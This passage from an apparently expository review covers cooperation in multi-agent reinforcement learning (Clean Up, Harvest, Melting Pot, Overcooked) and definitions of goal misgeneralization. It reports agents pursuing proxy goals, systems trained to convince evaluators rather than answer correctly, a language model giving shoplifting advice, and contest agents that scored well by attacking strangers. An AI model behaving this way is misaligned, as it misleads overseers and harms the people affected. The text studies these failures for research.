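Following that cue may be in an agent's own interest. McKee and colleagues sorted their human players into those who cleaned a lot and those who cleaned little. When all five players cleaned little, each collected about 110 apples. A player who cleaned a lot while the other four did not collected about 150, so even a selfish player had some reason to clean when nobody else would. When the other four cleaned a lot, a player collected more by cleaning little, about 466 apples compared with 372. Players chose how much to clean, so the figures may partly reflect differences in skill.

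More recent work suggests that simple learners do not easily learn to take turns without such help. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) tested agents that used *Q-learning*, which estimates the future reward of each action, in repeated games where agents compete to win each round. The agents' winnings were nearly equal, scoring 0.962 out of 1 on a standard fairness measure with five agents, but they alternated less well than agents choosing at random. Equal totals are not evidence of turn-taking, because two agents that win five rounds each have the same total whether they alternate or one wins the first five and the other the last five. A related study, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), found that with only two agents, one of them always won. This study covered just 20 training runs, and its agents had no river to watch and no reputation to maintain, so it does not contradict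 the Clean Up result. But it suggests that the turn-taking in Clean Up depended a good deal on that game's cues and rewards.

### Why training favours such rules

Training strengthens whatever has already paid off. McKee and colleagues' agents adjusted their network's weights θ after taking action a in state s, in proportion to

(G − V(s)) ∇ log π(a|s, θ),

where G is the total discounted reward that followed and V(s) is what the agent had expected. The last factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. If the action turned out better than expected, it becomes more common, and if worse, rarer. The agents in Gathering and Harvest used a form of Q-learning instead. Under either method, the update depends on how much reward followed an action and contains nothing about why it followed.

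An agent has no reason to learn more about its neighbour than its own reward requires. In Harvest, each agent sees the walls, apples and other agents in a window of the map around it. It can follow the rule "stay in this room and tag whoever comes in" using only what is in that window. Concern for others would also require an estimate of how well they are doing, which the window does not show directly, and making that estimate would not have earned the agent any more apples. The evidence that simplicity matters is indirect, however. The effect of network size in Gathering is consistent with it, but none of these studies compared how hard it is to learn a rule with how hard it is to learn concern.

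Timing also discourages cleaning. These agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of an apple now. Picking an apple brings an immediate reward, while the benefit of cleaning arrives later, in another part of the map, and goes to whoever happens to be there, so a learner can easily miss the connection between cleaning and its benefit. McKee and colleagues' reputation term made neglecting cleaning matter immediately, because an agent that fell behind lost reward on every step until it caught up. Hughes and colleagues describe its effect as nudging the population into trying behaviour it would otherwise not have discovered.

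Training can also strengthen only behaviour that occurs. Agents begin by moving more or less at random, and Hughes and colleagues point out that five random walkers will almost never keep to five separate stretches of river. If each had a one-in-ten chance of staying in its own stretch long enough to matter, and they moved independently, all five would do so once in 100,000 attempts. It is much more common for one cleaner to leave the river and another to arrive.

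Territories do form in Harvest, although that argument suggests they should be rare there too, probably because a territory in Harvest benefits the first agent that holds one. An agent with a beam gains by driving rivals out of the area around it, which walls help mark out. Dividing up the river in Clean Up benefits agents only once several of them do it together. Perolat and colleagues note that people in a laboratory game much like Harvest also formed territories, whereas people in Clean Up did not rely on them. The environment seems to determine which arrangement emerges, for people as well as for agents.

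Once an arrangement has emerged, the co-players' behaviour sustains it. A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that works because the co-players also follow it, though another pattern would have worked just as well. Leibo and colleagues saw two conventions in their hunting game, Wolfpack. Some pairs of wolves met first and then hunted together, while in others, the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner. Either method works if both wolves use it, but a wolf that waits beside the prey while its partner waits elsewhere catches nothing.

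In the two-patch orchard, the agent that stays left does well partly because its co-player stays right. When the co-player stays right, staying left earns more reward than crossing, so training reinforces it. The co-player's habit is strengthened in the same way. Neither agent needs to represent this pattern as an agreement. After a while neither agent crosses, so training no longer gives them practice at responding when the other does.

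In Harvest, the agents both followed the arrangement and enforced it. Perolat and colleagues estimated the rewards for agents with and without a tagging policy late in training, and found that an agent got more reward by tagging, however many of the others tagged. No agent could gain by giving up tagging, so the pattern was stable, even though the group as a whole would have got the most reward with seven agents that did not tag.

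### What the rules rely on

Each learned behaviour depends on particular features of its training environment, and these suggest where it would fail.

| Learned behaviour | What it relies on | What would probably break it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering: pick apples and ignore the rival | Fast regrowth; a co-player that does not attack | Scarce apples; an aggressive co-player |
| Harvest: hold an area and drive others out | Few entrances; a working beam; steady regrowth inside the area; a manageable number of rivals | New gaps in the walls; loss of the beam; more rivals; a patch that stops bearing |
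| Clean Up: go to the river when another agent leaves it | Visible departures or cleaning records; co-players that take their turns; pollution slow enough for one cleaner to keep up | Hidden records; co-players that never clean; faster pollution; a group too small to share the work |

These studies did not test the predictions in the last column. Like Leibo and colleagues, Perolat and colleagues trained new agents for each condition. McKee and colleagues froze their agents before observing them, but each group came from a single population and stayed in the condition it had trained in. The only change was that test episodes began with a clean river and a full orchard, while training episodes began with a polluted river and no apples. The groups still cooperated, but they would have encountered fairly clean rivers in training as well.

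None of these experiments shows a frozen agent failing to transfer. McKee and colleagues' turn-takers might or might not stay coordinated if they were moved into the anonymous condition without retraining. If they had learned to go to the river when they saw another agent leave it, they might keep taking turns, since departures would still be visible. If they had learned to act on the cleaning records, they would probably lose their coordination. The low score of agents trained in the anonymous condition from the start does not help determine which of these the turn-takers had learned.

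### Concern can use the same rules

Agents that cared about one another would also need territories and turns, because concern alone doesn't settle who does which job. All five might hurry to the river whenever it was dirty, leaving nobody to pick the apples, or all five might wait for someone else to pick while the apples went to waste. Housemates who are fond of each other may still keep a cleaning rota, and a visitor who saw it would be wrong to conclude that they are indifferent to each other. An agent's orderly behaviour is likewise no evidence *against* concern.

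The human players in Clean Up show that one pattern of behaviour can have mixed motives. They earned money for their own apples, and many may also have wanted to do their share. Reputation evidently mattered to them too, since on a seven-point scale they rated their worry about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 on average in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. But they still cleaned for 337 steps in the anonymous condition, where their behaviour is consistent with self-interest, habit or a sense of fairness.

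The evidence that the trained agents cared about one another is weakest in Harvest, where the holder of a territory used force to keep the others away from its trees while they stripped the rest of the map. Clean Up is less clear, but there is reason to doubt that the agents were altruistic there too, because the reputation penalty depended on how much they cleaned, not on how the others fared. Hughes and colleagues give a different reason, arguing that the reputation reward "cannot be interpreted as a pure taste for altruism" because by the end of training it was tiny beside the reward from apples. That reason is not convincing, because the reputation term could only be a penalty, and a penalty can shape behavior yet stay small because agents avoid it.

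Even if a preference did shape a rule, the trained network may no longer use that preference. In the two-patch orchard, an agent rewarded for its neighbour's apples as well as its own could learn to track how the neighbour is doing, or it could learn only to stay left. Either would earn the maximum reward in training. The housemates' rota has the same weakness. They may have drawn it up out of kindness, but if one of them breaks a leg, it will still assign her the stairs until somebody changes it.

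## What happens when the partner or the map changes

Learned cooperation can fail when an agent meets a new partner or when it moves to a new map. Researchers can test each change separately with frozen transfer. For social dilemmas, most of the evidence here is about new partners.

### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

In Melting Pot, researchers train a group of agents, the *focal population*, in one substrate (a game's map and rules), such as Clean Up. They then test some of these agents alongside a background population of unfamiliar bots, in scenarios the agents never trained in.

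The designers decide how each bot behaves by training it with rewards for particular events in the game, then writing a short program that switches between the behaviours it has learned. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning.

In *resident* scenarios, the trained agents outnumber the bots and have to keep cooperating despite a few outsiders. In *visitor* scenarios, the bots are the majority, and the trained agents may have to learn the bots' conventions. The 2021 version also had a *universalization* test, which fills every position with copies of one agent. Two copies of the orchard's "stay left" agent would both go to the left patch.

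The main score is the average return of the trained agents:

score = (sum of the returns of the m focal players) / m.

This formula leaves out the bots' returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two trained agents share a map with one bot. If all three share the resources, each gets 8 points. If the two agents drive the bot away, they get 10 each and the bot gets nothing. The total falls from 24 to 20, but the score rises from 8 to 10. Agents can therefore earn a high score by doing well for themselves among strangers, without any concern for the strangers.

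The testers then rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually a program that acts at random, and the best is usually an *exploiter*, a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario.

### Populations that cooperate only among themselves

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reported the first tests, which covered 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. The researchers used three learning algorithms, each with two kinds of reward. Some agents received only their own points, while others, called *prosocial*, received the average of all players' points.

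Some prosocial groups did well among themselves and badly with strangers. In Stag Hunt, one of the games, hunting stag succeeds only if one's partner also hunts stag. Suppose two stag hunters get 4 points each, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 2. If a fraction p of the other players hunt stag, hunting stag earns 4p on average, so it beats hunting hare only when p is above one half. It earns 4 among partners who all hunt stag but 0.8 among bots of which only one in five does, and with those bots the agent would do better to switch to hare.

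In training, the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well in Stag Hunt as the selfish versions. With unfamiliar partners, the prosocial versions scored closer to random. The same happened in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which partners need to agree on one of two options but prefer different ones. The researchers attribute this to the prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

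In this example, an agent that keeps hunting stag loses two points whenever it meets a hare hunter, and the hare hunter gains nothing, so its persistence is not a sign of concern for others. In other games, though, an agent that gives up points to benefit a bot lowers its own score, so generosity can look like failure on the main score. Across the 2021 suite, the bots earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. This could result from concern for others or from a habit of always cooperating.

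In Clean Up, the prosocial agents did better than the selfish ones. They were the only agents whose policies scored significantly better than random.

In the universalization test, copies of a single agent fill every position. In a game about running chemical reactions, one algorithm produced a group that did badly on this test, though it did well in training and in the other scenarios. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work. The orchard's two agents depend on each other in a similar way.

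The Stag Hunt result came from a single training run for each algorithm, and a later version of the tests did not reproduce it. Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and trained each algorithm three times. Prosocial agents still did worse overall, but they now did best in Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up and two versions of Harvest. Agapiou and colleagues had also changed the agents and the scenarios, so it is hard to say why the results differed. The simplest of the three algorithms moved from last place to first, probably because they had added a component that handles rewards of very different sizes. If such a detail can change the ranking, these averages are weak evidence about whether an other-regarding reward helps agents deal with strangers.

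The 2022 agents scored close to random with unfamiliar partners in several groups of games, including one called Collaborative Cooking. In one cooking scenario, the program that acted at random beat every trained agent, because the bots they were paired with were already competent cooks and the trained agents got in their way.

The rescaling can also make agents look better than they are. In a game called Coins, random behaviour loses many points. In an invented example where the random program scores −100 and the best agent 10, an agent that scores 0 gets (0 + 100)/(10 + 100), or about 0.91 out of 1. The trained agents' rescaled scores in Coins looked strong, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

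### What won the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition held in 2023, in which teams submitted agents for four substrates. Teams could practise on 22 published scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 others. The published Clean Up scenarios placed agents among altruists, free riders, turn-takers that clean first, or turn-takers that eat first. Eight of the 23 teams in the final ranking beat the best earlier Melting Pot agent.

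The winning team used hand-written rules for each game instead of learning, including some that let its agents recognise one another. In Territory: Rooms, nine players earn reward by claiming walls with a beam. The winning agents began each episode by turning and firing this beam in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the same sequence as an outsider and later tried to attack it. In Clean Up, they lined up along the western wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became the cleaners. Another leading team, which combined learned policies with hand-written strategies, also used a recognition signal in Territory: Rooms.

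Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, especially when the teams had written their rules by hand. In one episode, two submitted agents killed the only bot near them and then shared the territory, much as in the invented example above. The organisers had hoped to reward agents that promote everyone's welfare, and concluded that they should have measured it in several ways.

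The winning agents were hand-written, so they are not evidence of what reinforcement learning produces. They do show that agents can top a ranking for cooperation with strangers while treating strangers as enemies. They cooperated with whoever gave the signal, so a peaceful newcomer that did not know it would have looked like a target. The overall winner also came out worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma when Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight entries.

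### An agent that followed the wrong leader

An agent can also fail with a new partner when the two have nothing to compete over. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves around a three-dimensional world containing obstacles and coloured spheres. In each episode, it has to visit the spheres in an order that the environment picks at random. The agent receives a reward for entering the correct next sphere and a penalty for entering a wrong one, and it can see both.

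At the start of an episode, the agent does not know the order. It could find the order by trial and error, but in training it could often do something easier and follow a partner bot, the "expert", that visited the spheres in the correct order. The expert sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, which gave the agent a reason to remember the route. Training also included a separate task of predicting where the expert was relative to the agent. However, the agent's reward depended only on its own visits, not on following the expert. After training, it typically visited the spheres in the right order on its first try.

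At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in the worst possible order and never disappeared. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next and kept collecting penalties. It scored far below the 0 or 1 it would usually have got by doing nothing or moving at random.

The agent could see the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following and start exploring. It probably failed to use that information because the expert had always been right in training. Following had rarely led to a penalty, so the agent had little chance to learn what a penalty implied about its partner. Once learning has stopped, a penalty no longer changes the policy and is only part of what the agent observes, so the agent will respond to it only if training taught it how.

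In training, following the partner also meant visiting the spheres in the right order, so the agent's skill at imitation looked like skill at finding that order. The agent still steered skilfully around obstacles while following the anti-expert, which showed that it had kept its ability to navigate. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

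Shah and colleagues found this failure in an agent that another team had built to learn from others. They did not design the environment to produce the failure, as they had with some of their other examples, which makes this case more convincing. They note, however, that their examples are little evidence of how often such failures occur.

This case is weak evidence about concern for others, because the partner was a bot on a fixed course and the agent followed it because doing so had earned reward. But the agents in Clean Up may depend on their co-players in a similar way. If an agent has learned to go to the river whenever another player leaves it, a bot that wanders in and out without cleaning could repeatedly draw the agent away from the apples. The agent would look exceptionally public-spirited, but it would only be responding to a misleading cue.

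The team that built the imitating agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn to be selective about whom it copies. Shah and colleagues agree that more varied training is a natural remedy. But it is hard to anticipate every kind of variation that will matter.

### New kitchens in Overcooked

Melting Pot lets agents train on the substrate first, so it does not test them on unfamiliar maps. Much of the work on new maps uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in a small kitchen. In the version described in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Every player then receives 20 points, regardless of who did the work.

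Because the players share one reward, Overcooked cannot reveal whether an agent is concerned for its partner. In the orchard, an agent's utility was its own reward plus w times its co-player's reward. If both players always receive the same reward r, this becomes

U = r + wr = (1 + w)r.

Both cooks in Overcooked receive the same reward in every kitchen, so any weight w above −1 on the partner's reward leads to the same choices. Testing in more kitchens therefore will not distinguish a selfish cook from a devoted one. When cooperation fails, the cause may be a broken convention or a loss of skill, but not a lack of concern for the partner.

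*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) begins with an even simpler game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. A pair that trains together may learn a convention, such as red going up and blue going down. If another pair learns the reverse, a red agent from one pair and a blue agent from the other will head for the same square.

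Training with a variety of partners helped. An agent trained that way could learn to go wherever its partner did not, and it coordinated better with unfamiliar partners on the original grid. But it failed when the researchers moved the green squares and the starting positions. Jha and colleagues trained other agents with only one partner each but moved the squares and starting positions in every episode. These agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners on the original grid, which they had never seen, and scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. They also did well on 100 other new arrangements.

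Next, Jha and colleagues tried the same approach in Overcooked, using a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They trained every agent for 3 billion steps. Some agents trained in a single kitchen, with one of two methods designed to prepare them for unfamiliar partners. One method pairs the agent with a population of partners at different stages of learning. The other adds randomness to the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. When tested without further training, with new partners in 100 new kitchens, the agents from both single-kitchen methods scored zero in every kitchen.

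Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences of movements, such as going to the third square from the left and pressing a button, rather than how to make soup. The result fits that explanation, but the test changed both the kitchen and the partner. A broken convention alone would probably not produce scores of zero in every kitchen, since a capable cook could make soup alone in some of them. The agents had apparently lost the ability to cook as well as to coordinate.

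The agents trained in many kitchens did much better in the 100 new ones than the agents trained in one kitchen. Part of this advantage may come from the fact that the same program generated both the new kitchens and the many training kitchens. The results in five standard kitchens are stronger evidence. There, the agents trained in many kitchens coordinated better with unfamiliar agents, even though they had never seen the test kitchen and the agents trained in one kitchen had practised in it.

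The agents were also tested with people, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. Agents trained in many kitchens scored higher than those trained with a population of partners but lower than those trained with a randomised partner, though those agents had practised in the test kitchen. Participants rated the many-kitchen agents easier to work with, and these agents bumped into people less often than any others did. Jha and colleagues suggest that they had learned a general norm of keeping out of others' way. Even an agent with no concern for its partner has reason to follow this considerate-looking norm, because collisions waste time for both.

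This broader skill was also easy to weaken. Jha and colleagues trained copies of a many-kitchen agent for another 100 million steps, about 3% of its original training, in a single kitchen. The copies became better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen but worse at it in new kitchens.

Even in a familiar kitchen, an agent may fail with a new partner because it ends up in a situation it has never practised, such as a dish left on a particular counter, and the partner's conventions may have little to do with it. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create, and concluded that unpractised situations cause most failures with new partners in Overcooked. They therefore consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. In their new version, where players have different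 information and chance plays a part, practising every situation is not enough to coordinate well.

Other researchers have also begun to change partners and kitchens together. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, built a test for this because earlier work had typically kept either the training environment or the training partners the same. Jha and colleagues describe agents' results on the test as poor, but note that its generator could produce kitchens in which the task was impossible. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used 6,000 generated kitchens and tested agents in five unseen ones, alongside a program standing in for a human. Its method outscored the alternatives in all five. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* reports higher scores than earlier methods on the Overcooked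 Generalisation Challenge, among other tests. Its method creates partners during training and picks the ones the agent can learn most from, and it can choose kitchens in the same way. These improvements are not evidence that the agents care more about others, since the players still share one reward.

### Moving between social dilemmas

Most research on cooperating with unfamiliar teammates makes the same assumption of a shared reward. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, point out that agents trained this way never have to decide whether cooperation is worthwhile. In one of their games, two agents earn 1 point each if they meet in a corner that both of them value. Either can instead earn 0.2 points alone by going to the centre. Agents cannot move again once they reach a corner or the centre, so an agent that always tries to cooperate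 will get stuck in its own corner and earn nothing if its partner wants a different one.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues call this mistake *over-collaborative*. Like hunting stag next to a hare hunter, it leaves the agent worse off without helping the partner. The opposite mistake is to settle for the centre when the partner would have come to a shared corner. This game is closer to ordinary life than Overcooked, but it is not a social dilemma, because neither player can gain by exploiting the other.

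None of the studies discussed here moves a frozen policy from one social dilemma to another, so they do not show whether an agent that cleans the river in Clean Up would leave apples to regrow in Harvest.

One technical obstacle is that games in Melting Pot can differ in what agents observe and what they can do. The 2021 paper says that policies are "not transferable between substrates" for this reason. An agent trained in Clean Up has a cleaning action with no obvious counterpart in Harvest. If it behaved badly in Harvest, the reason might only be that the same output now produced a different action. Language models have less trouble with this because they can read the rules of each new game as text.

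The obstacle should be smaller between versions of the same game. Melting Pot includes one version of Harvest in which apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend, and another in which they grow in the open. An experimenter could train agents in the version with rooms, freeze their weights, and test the agents in the open version. The agents would no longer have a doorway to guard, so their behaviour would show whether they had learned any restraint or had preserved their apples only by keeping others out.

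## When a failed transfer counts as goal misgeneralization

Cooperation has failed to transfer when an agent keeps all its fruit even though its neighbour's trees are bare. The agent may be pursuing the reward it was trained on, which never included the neighbour's welfare. It may have been trained on a reward for helping but learned to pursue something else. It may be unable to help, or it may be following a rule that serves no goal. The two formal definitions of goal misgeneralization in the literature agree on only some of these cases.

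### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues start from a contrast between systems that pursue a goal, which they call "agents", and "devices", which run a fixed rule. Since every trained program in the orchard is an agent in the ordinary sense, *goal-seeker* is a clearer name for a system that pursues a goal. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy saw and did in the new environment. The definition compares two probabilities:

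p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ|R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ|d) η_dev(d)

In the first line, R is a candidate reward function, and p_agt(τ|R) is the probability that a goal-seeker pursuing R would produce this record. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight given to R before seeing the record, so the sum is an average over all candidate goals. The second line is the same average over fixed rules d.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories,

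p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Here "test reward" means the training reward measured in the new environment. Bayes' rule then indicates which goal the policy is probably pursuing, since η_agt(R|τ) is proportional to p_agt(τ|R) η_agt(R).

The result can depend heavily on which goals and rules are on the lists, even when the agent's behavior is the same. In an invented case, the agent stays in the left patch through five decisions, although its co-player is away and the right patch has more fruit. The candidate goals are collecting apples and being on the left, and the candidate rules are "always stay" and "always cross". The candidates on each list have equal weight, and each produces the choice it predicts 90% of the time. The record has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, under the goal of being on the left and is extremely unlikely under the goal of collecting apples, so the average over goals is about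 0.30. The average over rules is also 0.30, because "always stay" makes the same predictions as the goal of being on the left. Adding a third goal that would have sent the agent across lowers the average over goals to 0.20, and the agent then looks like a device. Adding two more rules that fit the record poorly instead lowers the average over rules to 0.15, and the agent looks like a goal-seeker.

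Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. One kind of path always led to the goal's former location, from any starting point. It was roughly 8 million times as probable under goal-seeking agents as under rule-following ones. Another kind wandered at random until it met a memorised route, and it had only a 7% probability of coming from a goal-seeker. Both results are what one would hope for, but the rules in this check could respond only to the type of square directly ahead, while the goal-seekers had access to their position on the grid. Rules that could also use position would probably have explained the first kind of path much better.

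Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without the two lists. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. They take the intended goal to be whatever the training score measures.

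This definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire it. That makes it easy to satisfy, since even a stone is capable of staying in place. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues therefore also require the other goal to be a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the maximum. They describe their account of capability as provisional.

Both definitions need care when there is a co-player. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that systems of several agents "do not naturally fit" their framework. One difficulty is that the co-player may have caused a low reward. If the co-player's policy is fixed, though, one can measure the agent's *regret*, which is the most it could have earned in that environment minus what it did earn.

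### An agent that still earns its reward

In the original orchard, each agent earned points only for its own apples. When its neighbour's patch is bare, an agent trained this way gets 5 points by keeping everything and 3 by giving some up. If it keeps everything, its regret is zero, so it does not meet Langosco and colleagues' condition of low test reward. It is also doing well at the goal it was scored on in training, so Shah and colleagues' definition does not apply either. An observer who expected it to share was mistaken, having read concern for the neighbour into behaviour that self-interest explained equally well.

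The agent's designers may still be disappointed. Shah and colleagues borrow a distinction between three objectives. The *ideal objective* is what the designers wish for, the *design objective* is what they build into the training score, and the *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does. *Goal misgeneralization* is a gap between the design and revealed objectives, while *misspecification* is a gap between the ideal and design objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of misspecification in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

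For the selfish picker, the design objective and the revealed objective are the same, so whether anything went wrong depends on the ideal objective, meaning what the designer wanted. A researcher who wanted to know whether selfish learners would make peace got an answer, but a company that wanted considerate pickers wrote the wrong reward. One could call the company's case goal misgeneralization by taking "the intended goal" to mean what the company wanted, but that would suggest training in more varied orchards as the remedy, which would only make the agent more reliably selfish.

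Calling a failure goal misgeneralization requires knowing what training rewarded, and sometimes nobody does. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave advice on shoplifting although its developers had tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They suspected goal misgeneralization, since the model may have seen few harmful requests in training and simply learned to be informative. But the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this answer too. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

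*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together. Designers who want an agent to value its neighbour's apples 0.8 times as much as its own might mistakenly set that weight to 0.3 in the reward, and the agent might then learn only to stay on the left.

### An agent rewarded for sharing that keeps the fruit

Suppose the designers did use an other-regarding reward, which counts the agent's own apples plus 0.8 times its co-player's. When the co-player's patch is bare, the agent would get a reward of 5 for keeping everything and 6.2 for ceding some, but it keeps everything. When its co-player is away, it crosses to the richer patch, so it isn't just following a rule to stay left. A little tuning would get it to share. This agent competently pursues its own apples, although training rewarded something else, and it meets both definitions.

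Training can easily leave this fault in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an environment non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for a *proxy goal*, a stand-in for the true goal, is also best for the true goal. They call it distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal. The orchard with two healthy patches is non-distinguishing, because staying left is best both for an agent's own apples and for the weighted sum. The orchard with a bare patch is distinguishing, with a shortfall of 1.2 on the true goal.

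If one training episode in 100 has a bare patch, an agent that never shares loses 1.2 points in that episode, or 0.012 points per episode on average. That is about 0.13% of the roughly 9 points it would otherwise earn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops at any policy within ε of the best average return. If the share of distinguishing environments is at most ε, one of the policies training might stop at pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does worse on the true goal as a result. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible, but its likelihood depends on which policies the learner tends to find.

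An agent may also learn a mixture of goals. In Monster Gridworld, another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shielded agent destroys any monster that runs into it. Agents that trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they had often destroyed all the monsters early on, but they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still gathered some apples, so their behaviour lay somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing only shields. An orchard agent might similarly train on a weight of 0.8 and behave as if the weight were 0.3. It would keep all its fruit in the bare-patch test, as a wholly selfish agent would, but share when sharing meant giving up less.

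### An agent that cannot help

If the agent can't see its neighbour's trees, the same refusal to share reflects a limit on its capabilities, because no tuning could make it respond to hunger that never appears in its observations. Shah and colleagues illustrate this limit with an imaginary assistant that books flights by weighing cost, stops and night travel. It is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because changing the three weights could make it do so, but it can't choose by a fourth feature that it doesn't record.

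The agent with the restricted view meets one definition of goal misgeneralization but not the other. It still picks its own apples skilfully but earns less than it could under the training reward, which is enough to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, because the agent can't pursue the intended goal, and they added the capability requirement to exclude such cases. "Capability failure" usually means that the agent is no longer competent at anything. Their broader usage is better for asking whether an agent has concern for others, because an agent that can't detect need has had no chance to show whether it would respond.

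Some cases are mixed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent needs capability even to judge whether a target is worth pursuing, because it has to estimate whether and how it can reach the target. Suppose the orchard agent sees the bare trees but wrongly predicts that its neighbour could not reach any fruit it left. It would keep the fruit and appear indifferent to its neighbour. If brief tuning corrected the prediction, the agent would count as capable under Shah and colleagues' definition, and its prediction error would be mistaken for a wrong goal.

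### A rule with no goal behind it

The hardest case to classify is the agent that always stays left, whether its neighbour is hungry or absent. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a fixed rule is a device, so it cannot misgeneralize a goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition it probably can, because the agent picks the left patch efficiently, which takes some skill, so its behaviour is consistent with the goal "gather apples on the left". Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly distinguish goal misgeneralization, which involves a shortcut *reward function*, from learning a shortcut policy.

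According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), goals characteristically steer behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve them and combine with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Habits need not change in this way, as the animal research mentioned earlier found. By this standard, an orchard agent with the goal of being on the left would find a way round a new fence, while one that had only learned a sequence of steps would walk into it.

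Some conventions also cannot be captured by any reward function of the usual kind. Suppose a considerate agent may pick either side, provided it keeps to the same side in the morning and the afternoon. Let its rewards be L₁ and R₁ for going left or right in the morning, and L₂ and R₂ in the afternoon. For both acceptable patterns to beat both unacceptable ones, L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ must each be greater than L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible, because the two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem of this kind for rewards that depend only on the most recent state. A reward can capture the convention if the state records where the agent went in the morning. Without that record, an experimenter using Langosco and colleagues' definition could search every candidate reward, find none that fits the convention,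 and wrongly conclude that the agent had no goal.

When the definitions disagree, reporting that the agent follows a rule tied to its training environment is more informative than insisting on either label. As in ordinary goal misgeneralization, the rule fails because training rewarded the right thing but did not separate it from a proxy. Unlike an agent pursuing a goal, however, an agent following such a rule won't use new skills or find new routes to reach an outcome.

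### Diagnosing a particular failure

These distinctions can be put in order, so that each question arises only once the earlier ones have answers.

1. Write down the training reward. Compare what the agent earned under it in the test with the most it could have earned with the same co-player. If the two are close, this is not goal misgeneralization. Either the designers left something they wanted out of the reward, or an observer expected something that nobody had trained for.
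2. If the agent fell well short, tune a copy of it briefly in the test environment. Unless the copy learns to do well much faster than a new agent does, treat the failure as one of capability.
3. If the copy does learn quickly, look for another goal, one that takes some skill, at which the original agent did nearly as well as possible. If there is none, its behaviour has simply broken down.
4. If there is such a goal, check whether it explains the agent's behaviour better than a fixed rule would, including from unfamiliar starting points. If it does, both definitions count the failure as goal misgeneralization. Otherwise the agent is following an environment-bound rule, and the definitions may disagree.

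The table applies this procedure to five versions of the orchard agent. "Shared" means the agent is rewarded for its own apples plus 0.8 times its co-player's.

| Training reward | Behaviour in the test | Earned / best possible | Brief tuning | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own apples | Keeps all the fruit | 5 / 5 | Not needed | Observer's mistake or misspecified reward |
| Shared | Keeps all the fruit, but crosses when alone | 5 / 6.2 | Works | Goal misgeneralization |
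| Shared | Keeps all the fruit; cannot see the neighbour's trees | 5 / 6.2 | Fails | Capability failure |
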